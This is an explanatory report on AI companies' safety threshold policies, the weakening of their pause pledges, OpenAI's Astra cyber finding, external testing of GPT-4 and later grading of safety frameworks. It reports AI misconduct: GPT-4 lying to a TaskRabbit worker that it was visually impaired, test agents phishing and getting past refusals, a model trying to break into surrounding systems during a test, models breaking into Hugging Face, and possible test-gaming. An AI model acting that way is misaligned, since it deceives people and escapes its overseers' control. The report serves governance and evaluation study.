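So the model's compute grows tenfold, and the compute rule requires only one test along the way. The rule based on elapsed time may require another. On the cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the run would take about 159 days and would reach 4 × 10^25 FLOP after 53 of them. A test three months after the start would come at roughly 6 × 10^25. Better training methods would bring the compute-based tests forward. If they were twice as efficient as those behind the last tested model, the compute rule would require tests at 2 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP of actual arithmetic.

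Anthropic relied on a safety margin to cover the gaps between tests. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. If the model at 10^25 only just avoids a warning, the danger should begin no earlier than about 6 × 10^25, which is after the next test at 4 × 10^25. If the model only just avoids a warning there too, the danger should begin no earlier than 2.4 × 10^26, well after this run ends.

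This works only if the factor of six is right, which seems hard to confirm. A biology test measures how well a model answers questions, and Anthropic had no established way to convert the results into how many more FLOP of training would bring the model to the danger threshold. The company acknowledged that nobody could yet put an upper limit on what a model can do. A model in the middle of training is especially hard to judge, because it has not yet had the later training that brings out many of its abilities.

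### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action by the model. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each category. In cybersecurity, a medium-risk model might double a skilled attacker's speed on important tasks. A high-risk model could develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help. A critical-risk model could do this for "all software projects", or could devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

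OpenAI would grade each model twice, with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. Unlike in Anthropic's system, safeguards could therefore lower a model's grade. A model graded critical without safeguards could stay in training if OpenAI judged that its safeguards lowered the grade to high.

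*OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI would run these tests at least every time effective compute doubled. In the run described above, the tests would come at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, closer together than Anthropic's. To leave a margin of safety, OpenAI planned to forecast risks so that safeguards would be ready in time. It would also test versions of the model it had specially trained for the dangerous task, to see the worst the model could do.

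A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to a cross-company Safety Advisory Group. The group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. The board could therefore stop a run without rewriting the policy. But only a month earlier, Altman had survived the board's attempt to dismiss him and most of the directors had left, so staff might reasonably have wondered how often a new board would overrule him.

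The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleasantly surprised by the framework but thought its critical thresholds were too high. The autonomy threshold supports this view. A model could meet it by being able to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers despite their security, and by then it would be very late to start deciding whether to stop training.

### Google DeepMind's more cautious wording

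Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 set "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further improvement. It planned to have the system working by early 2025. The compute rule would require one test of the example run, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

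If a model came close to one of the levels, Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan, which might include pausing release or further development. Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would stop in certain circumstances, while Google DeepMind listed stopping only as a possibility.

### How the promises to stop changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced a beta version in April 2025, has only two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches High needs strong enough safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Strictly speaking, this requires a halt only until OpenAI has worked out what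 the safeguards should be. The framework also requires the safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI said it made the revision because it could now improve models through better reasoning with less additional training than before, so it was releasing them more often and needed faster tests. It tied its main tests to releases, with others during development, and no longer required a test at every doubling of compute.

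OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangers with firm thresholds. To be listed, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applied only to dangers OpenAI could name and measure. This is a serious weakness if the worst dangers are ones that nobody has thought of or knows how to test for. OpenAI does have a second list of dangers that it studies without setting firm thresholds, including models that deliberately do badly on tests.

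Some changes weakened OpenAI's rule, but the new definition of critical cyber ability strengthened it. The 2023 definition required working attacks on all software projects, which no realistic set of tests could demonstrate. The 2025 definition requires them only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can reach the threshold sooner and OpenAI can more easily test whether it has.

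The new framework also made OpenAI's promise to hold back depend partly on what other companies did, because it allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argued that the world would already be more dangerous by then, and its own safeguards would do less to reduce the risk. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, tell the public, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

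Anthropic had made a similar change earlier, in October 2024. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels", and it repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). But the 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without them, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

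In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons, but could not rule it out. This is how a threshold policy should work. However, Anthropic met the ASL-3 security standard only after narrowing it. Eight days before applying the safeguards, it had dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

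The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind, even if other companies did not stop. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, and includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic would still delay a model that posed a significant catastrophic risk if it had a clear lead over other companies, but makes no such promise if they are level with it or ahead. Instead of the old pledge, it publishes a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers examine some of the reports.

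Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping while rivals raced ahead would not help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests often gave unclear results and that the highest levels of security might be impossible without government help.

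This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic could have foreseen most of it in 2023, when it already had competitors and expected the safeguards to be hard to build. It still called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. That promise turned out to depend on Anthropic's view of the race.

Google DeepMind had less to withdraw. In 2025 it expanded its framework to cover models that might resist human control and, later, models that are very good at manipulating people. It also said its decision to adopt the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's precautions achieve much less if the others don't take them. All three companies now make their restraint depend to some extent on their rivals'. If each waits for the others, none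 has to stop first, so a general halt would need an agreement or a law.

### OpenAI applies its rule to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that internal tests over the previous few days had shown a large advance in the company's upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI concluded that it could "not rule out" that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had put previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

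OpenAI said it would isolate test environments, limit Astra's access to networks and tools, and protect its parameters better. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also began to monitor the model for dangerous actions whenever it worked as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also told the US government, and that a White House official described this disclosure as voluntary. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) noted that this might be the first time a leading company had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

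Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Much of the work on Astra was also waiting for more secure computers. If the new monitoring system raised a top-priority alarm, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was false; otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

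On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one set of tests, experts had Astra attack a well-defended browser. It found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also found and used two others that nobody had reported.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model that recognised the trap would also have scored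 zero. OpenAI had already restarted its large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI partly kept its promise. It acted as soon as it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for certainty. It delayed valuable work and told the public why. But it continued developing Astra at a smaller scale under stricter controls, and stopped only the activities that did not meet them. Whether this met the commitment to "halt further development" depends on when OpenAI had specified an adequate standard, and outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of that timing.

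The threshold was one reason for slowing down, but OpenAI's September account also linked the two-week pause to the break-in at Hugging Face. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, and OpenAI had never before designated a model as Critical, so the models that broke into another company's systems were ones the framework had allowed OpenAI to keep developing. This suggests that the Critical threshold was too high to be the point at which safeguards in development became strict. OpenAI seemed to accept something like this when it said that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework and would revise the framework.

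### The dispute over the Preparedness team

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, days before the finding about Astra. The team's job was to assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as part of streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

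OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying it understood the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin added OpenAI's answer and acknowledged that she should have asked for it before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

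The two accounts agree that different people lead the work on different dangers. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily settle that. The work clearly continued, since OpenAI tested Astra and acted on the results in early August. It matters more whether anyone below the head of safety still had the job of looking at all the dangers together, and Constantin wrote that no single team did. That would be important in a case like Hugging Face, where a model's skill at cyberattacks became dangerous because the model also acted without authorisation. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left recently, so the work had lost two leaders in a short time.

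### What a company's own rule is worth

The best argument for threshold policies is that their promises are specific enough for people to notice when a company breaks or changes them. Unlike OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, its cyber threshold is defined in fairly plain words by what a model has to be able to do. When OpenAI invoked it in August, everyone could look up what the company had promised to do next. The Effective Altruism Forum summary of the beta version praised OpenAI for deciding publicly and in advance how test results would affect development. These policies also give employees something to point to when a manager wants to go ahead anyway.

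The main objection is that the company writes the rule, runs the tests, decides what the results mean and can change the rule when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before the standard took effect and, when the models it had worried about were close, dropped its promise to stop even if other companies did not. OpenAI alone decided both that Astra was critically dangerous and that it was safe enough to release. Mowshowitz noted in 2023 that OpenAI's framework would work only if the company honoured its spirit and did not game the measurements.

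Companies need to be able to correct errors in these policies, because nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good thresholds for the models of 2026. OpenAI's new definition of critical cyber ability was better than the old one. But an outside body could approve the changes, or at least see the test results behind them, and none of the three companies gave anyone that power.

The policies have been useful as warnings and as plans for preparing safeguards, but much weaker at stopping a company that wants to continue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. The separate Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including requirements that go beyond the law, which OpenAI can lower without asking a regulator.

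## How the plans and the models were checked in 2023

Under the threshold policies, each company tested its own models and decided what the results meant. Outsiders also did some checking in 2023. OpenAI let outside experts test GPT-4 before its release, the White House persuaded companies to promise more such testing, and researchers graded the safety policies that six companies had written for the British government. The GPT-4 tests went furthest because the testers had access to the model itself.

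### Outside experts try GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). More than 50 experts took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. They red-teamed the model, which means they looked for flaws the way an attacker would. Some of the versions they used had very few safety measures, and others had measures that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023.

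The experts put the same questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research and was no less accurate. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers often contained mistakes that could have ruined an attempt to build a weapon. In cybersecurity, it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at turning those flaws into attacks.

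One expert connected GPT-4 to software that could search the chemical literature, suggest changes to a molecule and check what suppliers had for sale. The combined system found chemicals for sale that resembled a leukaemia drug. The expert ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address. OpenAI could not tell whether this was a mistake. Someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for a dangerous compound, which is a good reason to test a model together with the tools people will give it.

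OpenAI made GPT-4 safer by using the findings to retrain it, and the final model responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. But OpenAI chose the experts, and it acknowledged that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably affected which risks they noticed. It described their work as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

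OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect the race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI did not have to follow outside advice, and it went ahead with the launch in March.

### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could make money, buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines and change its approach when something went wrong. If a model can do all this, the damage it could do is much harder to estimate, because people might have to deal with thousands or millions of copies running for years. ARC assumed that somebody had already stolen or leaked the model, so the test did not require it to break out of its developer's computers.

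A language model only produces text, so ARC wrote a program to turn that text into actions. The program gave the model a goal and a list of actions it could take, such as running a command or opening a web page. The model wrote down its reasoning and chose an action. The program carried out the action, added the result to the text and sent everything back to the model for the next step. The model could also delegate parts of the job to copies of itself.

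In one of these tests, which became famous, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then wrote to the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The model deceived the worker because this was useful for its task, but the deception was only one step of a long job, and OpenAI had picked its published examples to illustrate particular worries. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at the whole job of copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

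Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the evaluators' own account later that year, by which time the group had become METR. They tested four agents, each made of a model and a program like the one above. One used a pre-release version of GPT-4, two used the released version and one used Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Each agent tried 12 tasks that the researchers thought were easier than surviving in the outside world. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and the hardest included stealing a real student's login details with a fake email. (The student had agreed to this, and the researchers intercepted the emails.)

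The best agent completed four tasks, and the others completed one or two. No agent completed any of the remaining eight. In the phishing test, an agent based on the released GPT-4 researched a different person with the same name as the student. It then made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a website. The Claude agent had to make sure its own program would restart after a failure. It guessed wrongly where the program was and ran a command that would have shut the program down if it had been on that machine.

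The researchers wanted to measure the agents' abilities, not their willingness to use them. When an agent refused a step, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the agent usually carried on. This was sensible because someone who stole a model could train it not to refuse.

### Why the result could not clear the released model

OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and did not let ARC fine-tune the model (train it a little further, in this case on the dangerous task itself). The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about these abilities. OpenAI published the report on the day it launched the model, without waiting for a better test.

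Kinniment and colleagues later tested the missing version, the released GPT-4, and found that it completed a few more tasks than the early version. The researchers thought that OpenAI's training to make the released version more helpful and less harmful might also have made it better at acting alone. The evidence is thin, because each agent tried each task only once and the released model could also process much more text at once. But it suggests that a tester who sees only an early version may underestimate the product's abilities, even though the product has had more safety training.

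They thought it "highly unlikely" that casual users could get the versions of GPT-4 or Claude they had tested anywhere near the danger level without fine-tuning. But their results would give little assurance about a next-generation model trained with 100 times as much effective compute, unless somebody also tested that model during pre-training. Anthropic's September 2023 rule, which called for a test at every fourfold increase, would have required three tests during an increase of that size.

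In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) wrote that outside testers would do better work if they had the model before its safety training, related models to compare it with, and permission to fine-tune it. They also thought that current frontier models should get at least six months of outside testing before release. Much of their paper is about the testers' independence. A company that chooses the testers and controls their access can pick friendly ones and in effect veto any test it dislikes. OpenAI had both kinds of control over the outside testing of GPT-4, although METR did publish its own report and the full records of its later tests.

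Companies have a reasonable case for limiting access to their models. Each extra person with access makes a leak more likely, and a company cannot take back a leaked model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that testers could work through a controlled online connection, without holding a copy. This would have addressed most of the security concern about letting ARC test the final version of GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to offer to the public through the same kind of connection.

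### The White House collects promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, and to draw on independent experts for every major public release the commitments covered. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text, lists risks the tests should pay attention to, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, and a model's ability to copy itself, which ARC had just been testing for. The companies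 also promised to publish reports on their new models, including the safety tests they had run and the important limitations they had found.

The promises about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. So they did not cover models already on sale, or new models no better than GPT-4 from companies that were catching up. Nobody had defined "overall more powerful", so in practice each company could decide whether its next model counted.

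Eight more companies joined in September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reported. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the company's current best. This was a clear improvement, because a company behind the leaders now had to have its next big model tested too. But it left out smaller models and all models the company had already released.

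The promise of outside testing was also tied to public releases, so a company could use a powerful new model internally for months before the promise applied. The commitments did address one danger that exists before release, theft. The companies agreed to limit which employees could access the parameters of unreleased models, to store them securely and to watch for disloyal insiders, but did not agree to let outsiders check that they had done so.

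Nobody had the job of enforcing the commitments. Claims Journal (2023) reported that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A company could have said that it had kept its promise about outside experts after a brief review by two friendly academics. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

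The commitments were still of some use. Fifteen companies had publicly agreed to test for dangerous capabilities, among other things, and journalists and researchers could compare what the companies later did with what they had promised.

### Six companies show their policies to the British government

Britain held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. The government asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and they did so on 27 October. The same day, the government published its own guidance, which listed 42 good practices in nine categories. The categories included securing models against theft, checking training data, sharing information with governments, and "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for the approach in the threshold policies.

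Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the guidance in a quick review for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Fifteen researchers scored each company on all 42 practices. A company got two points if its policy clearly met the practice, one if it might, and none if it did not, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked each score.

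| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No threshold policy yet |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished threshold policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Threshold policy still unfinished |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on sharing information, and no promise of outside audits |
| Meta | 48% | Protecting model parameters and preventing misuse |

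The gap between the top and bottom scores is large enough to be meaningful, but the order in the middle isn't meaningful, since Microsoft and OpenAI were about one point apart out of 84. Each practice counted equally, so a company without any plan for dangerous capabilities could make up the points with good answers on less important practices. Meta's low score partly reflects its policy of publishing its models' parameters, which rules out some of the misuse controls the guidance recommended.

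The review measured how well the companies had described their practices. Anthropic seems to have misread the questions about training data as questions about its users' data, so it lost points for writing nothing about how it chose or audited its training material. The reviewers could not tell whether it had done this well or badly. A company could also have earned full marks for describing a safeguard it had never put in place. The same problem has come up in later scorecards.

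Still, the comparison was useful for finding gaps that all six companies shared. None had invited outsiders to examine its training data or met the guidance on preparing for the worst kinds of misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly. None did especially well at sharing information with governments. All six got full marks for doing research on AI safety, but the reviewers thought this suggested that the government had worded that practice too vaguely.

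*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that most of the requests in the government's guidance were fine but that some things were "glaringly missing, like independent risk assessments". It judged none of the companies' policies close to adequate, though it considered some much better than others. If the government did not ask for an independent assessment of the risks, even a perfect score would have shown only that a company had a complete set of policies.

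### What people in the field wanted

Many people who worked on AI safety and governance, including people at the companies, wanted more outside checking than existed. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed experts from AGI companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, 25 of whom worked at an AGI company. Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI companies should do on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or said that they did not know.

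Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed that the companies should have third parties audit their models. Of the 37 people who answered a question about audits of how a company is governed, 86.5% were in favour. Ninety-two percent supported pausing development if a company detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and 78% agreed that companies should register large training runs with a government. On average, the experts agreed with 85% of the statements.

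These results reflect the views of a particular community in the spring of 2023, and a sample of machine learning researchers or company executives might have answered quite differently. The researchers chose whom to invite and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. The list leaned towards specialists in AGI safety and governance, and included few people from fields like aviation or nuclear power, which have run safety systems for decades. Invitees who cared most about the subject may also have been more likely to respond.

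The statements were also vague enough to attract agreement, as Schuett and colleagues pointed out. Hardly anybody would object to a pause when the danger is "sufficient", but people may disagree completely about when that is. The companies' own staff supported pausing somewhat less than the other respondents did, with an average of 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. They were also less supportive of telling a government before releasing a powerful model, with an average of 0.5 against 1.2. The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant, but both measures would limit a company's freedom to act.

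So the survey is weak evidence that any particular audit or pause would have had wide support. It is better evidence that audits had support inside the companies, where people backed them about as strongly as anyone else.

### Nobody outside followed a training run

In the same survey, 94% agreed that companies should assess the risks before they train a powerful model. Schuett and colleagues found no public information on whether any AGI company did this.

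Outsiders did not observe the training itself. OpenAI recruited its experts after GPT-4's main training was over. They saw only the versions OpenAI gave them, which were several from the months of further training that followed, and OpenAI changed the model because of what they found. OpenAI had tested some earlier checkpoints itself, and the outside experts would have learned of a bad result only if OpenAI had told them. The White House's testing commitments took effect at release, and the reviewers at the Leverhulme Centre read only documents.

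Anderljung and colleagues argued that checking a model only after training was too late. Before a run, outsiders could study similar, smaller models and look at the training data to estimate what the big model would be able to do. During the run, they could test the model at intervals and judge whether it was becoming more capable than the company's safeguards could handle. Developers can often fix a problem more easily if they find it early.

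They also argued against leaving this to the companies. Tobacco firms hid what they knew about smoking for about fifty years, and an AI company would face some of the same temptations. Even an honest company might miss things, because a model can behave in far more ways than its own staff will think to try. But they warned that bad outside checking could be worse than none if it made people feel safe. Their example was Enron, an energy company whose outside auditors failed to report its fraud, partly because they were not independent enough.

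Testing during a training run would have been hard to arrange in 2023 because few people outside the companies knew how to do it and the tests were new. The first attempts would probably have been rough, but the same difficulties applied to a company's own tests, and Anthropic promised to run those anyway. In 2026, some companies first let outside evaluators work inside them for long enough to see more than a finished model.

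### Government testers since 2023

Governments have gained more access to models since 2023. That year, Britain set up a £100 million taskforce to have neutral third parties assess the risks of AI. It became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and is now called the AI Security Institute. Its staff have tested some models before release, by agreement with the companies.

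The United States has also relied on agreements, starting with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two earlier agreements had been updated and were still in effect. CAISI can now test all five companies' models before public release, and can do some of this testing in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

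The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI similarly gave ARC an early version of GPT-4 with few safety measures. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Government testers can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit would not get. But CAISI concentrates on national security, and testing whether a model helps build weapons may not reveal whether it would resist its developer's control.

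The agreements are voluntary. When they were announced, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that might require clearance for new models. It issued an order in June, but the government's review of GPT-6 Astra that summer was still voluntary.

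## How later plans were graded and whether companies kept to them

Since the 2023 review of six companies' policies for the Bletchley summit, graders have used longer lists of criteria but still depend heavily on what companies publish. The companies have also had three years to keep or break their promises, and in 2026 two of them disclosed tests that had gone badly wrong.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

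At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks of their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks companies had published. The work came from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The study's 65 criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers did not expect AI companies to meet that standard yet.

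The researchers sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria that were more important in their judgement. A framework could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores. The team published its reasons for all 780 marks.

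One criterion is whether a company describes, at least in words, the most harm it is willing to risk in each area of danger. Meta got 75% because it listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50%. It gave a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but no limit for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

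Meta's 75% had only a small effect on its total. A related criterion asks how likely a company is willing to let each harm be, and Meta got 10% for that. Almost every company got nothing for explaining how it had chosen its limits. Meta's mark for this whole topic was therefore 22%, and its mark for analysing risks, which includes the topic, was 27%. It got 23% for identifying risks, 20% for reducing them and 15% for governance, so its overall score was

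(23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4 ≈ 21%.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, so it is more useful to compare these scores with what the companies had already shown they could write. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would have earned 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can make a senior person responsible for risk without a scientific breakthrough, but only Anthropic described such a position in detail.

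Almost every company did badly on some criteria. No company scored more than 10% for having a way to discover kinds of danger it had not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum acceptable success rate for attempts to trick a model.

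### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. In its first AI Safety Index, in late 2024, seven experts assessed six companies, and the best overall grade was a C. The fourth edition, the summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* (2026), covered nine companies and used 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to how openly a company shares information.

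The Institute collects public evidence and sends the companies a questionnaire. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. The experts then give each company a letter grade in each area, and the Institute averages their grades. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't trace a grade back to particular facts, as they can with SaferAI, which publishes its reasons.

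This table compares the summer 2026 grades with SaferAI's scores:

| Company | SaferAI framework score | Index, overall | Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | F |
| xAI | 16% | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
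| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

Letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C in the summer edition, but its summer score was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for a score of 0.65, but 0.7 would have earned a D-.

Companies have consistently scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their preparations for keeping control of extremely capable AI. No company got more than a D in either 2025 edition, and The Independent reported that five of the eight companies got an F in the winter edition. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

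For one existential safety indicator in the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute looked for an explicit strategy for controlling or aligning AGI and a plan that put numerical limits on the chance of failure. Its staff listed Anthropic's three scenarios from 2023 and OpenAI's later account of its safety principles as evidence of planning. But they did not find an explicit strategy at either company, or a numerical plan at any of the eight companies.

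It is fair to ask companies that say they are building AGI for a strategy. Demands for numbers are harder to meet honestly, because nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a future model will escape its developer's control. A company could publish a precise figure with very little evidence for it. Still, a company that admits it cannot estimate this risk has not shown that the risk is small.

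### What the grades leave out

SaferAI put Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while the Index put Google DeepMind well ahead. Both results could be right, because SaferAI graded only the frameworks, while the Index also counted things like research and public reporting. Meta's framework included more specific scenarios and firmer wording than Google DeepMind's. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the Index does not certify how safely any particular model performs.

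A framework can also score well without being good. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could define its danger thresholds clearly but set them so high that no test would give a warning in time. Their scale is also coarse. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances, and got the same 50% for its policy on halting as OpenAI did for promising to "halt further development". Anthropic also got 50%, for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it published before weakening its promise to stop.

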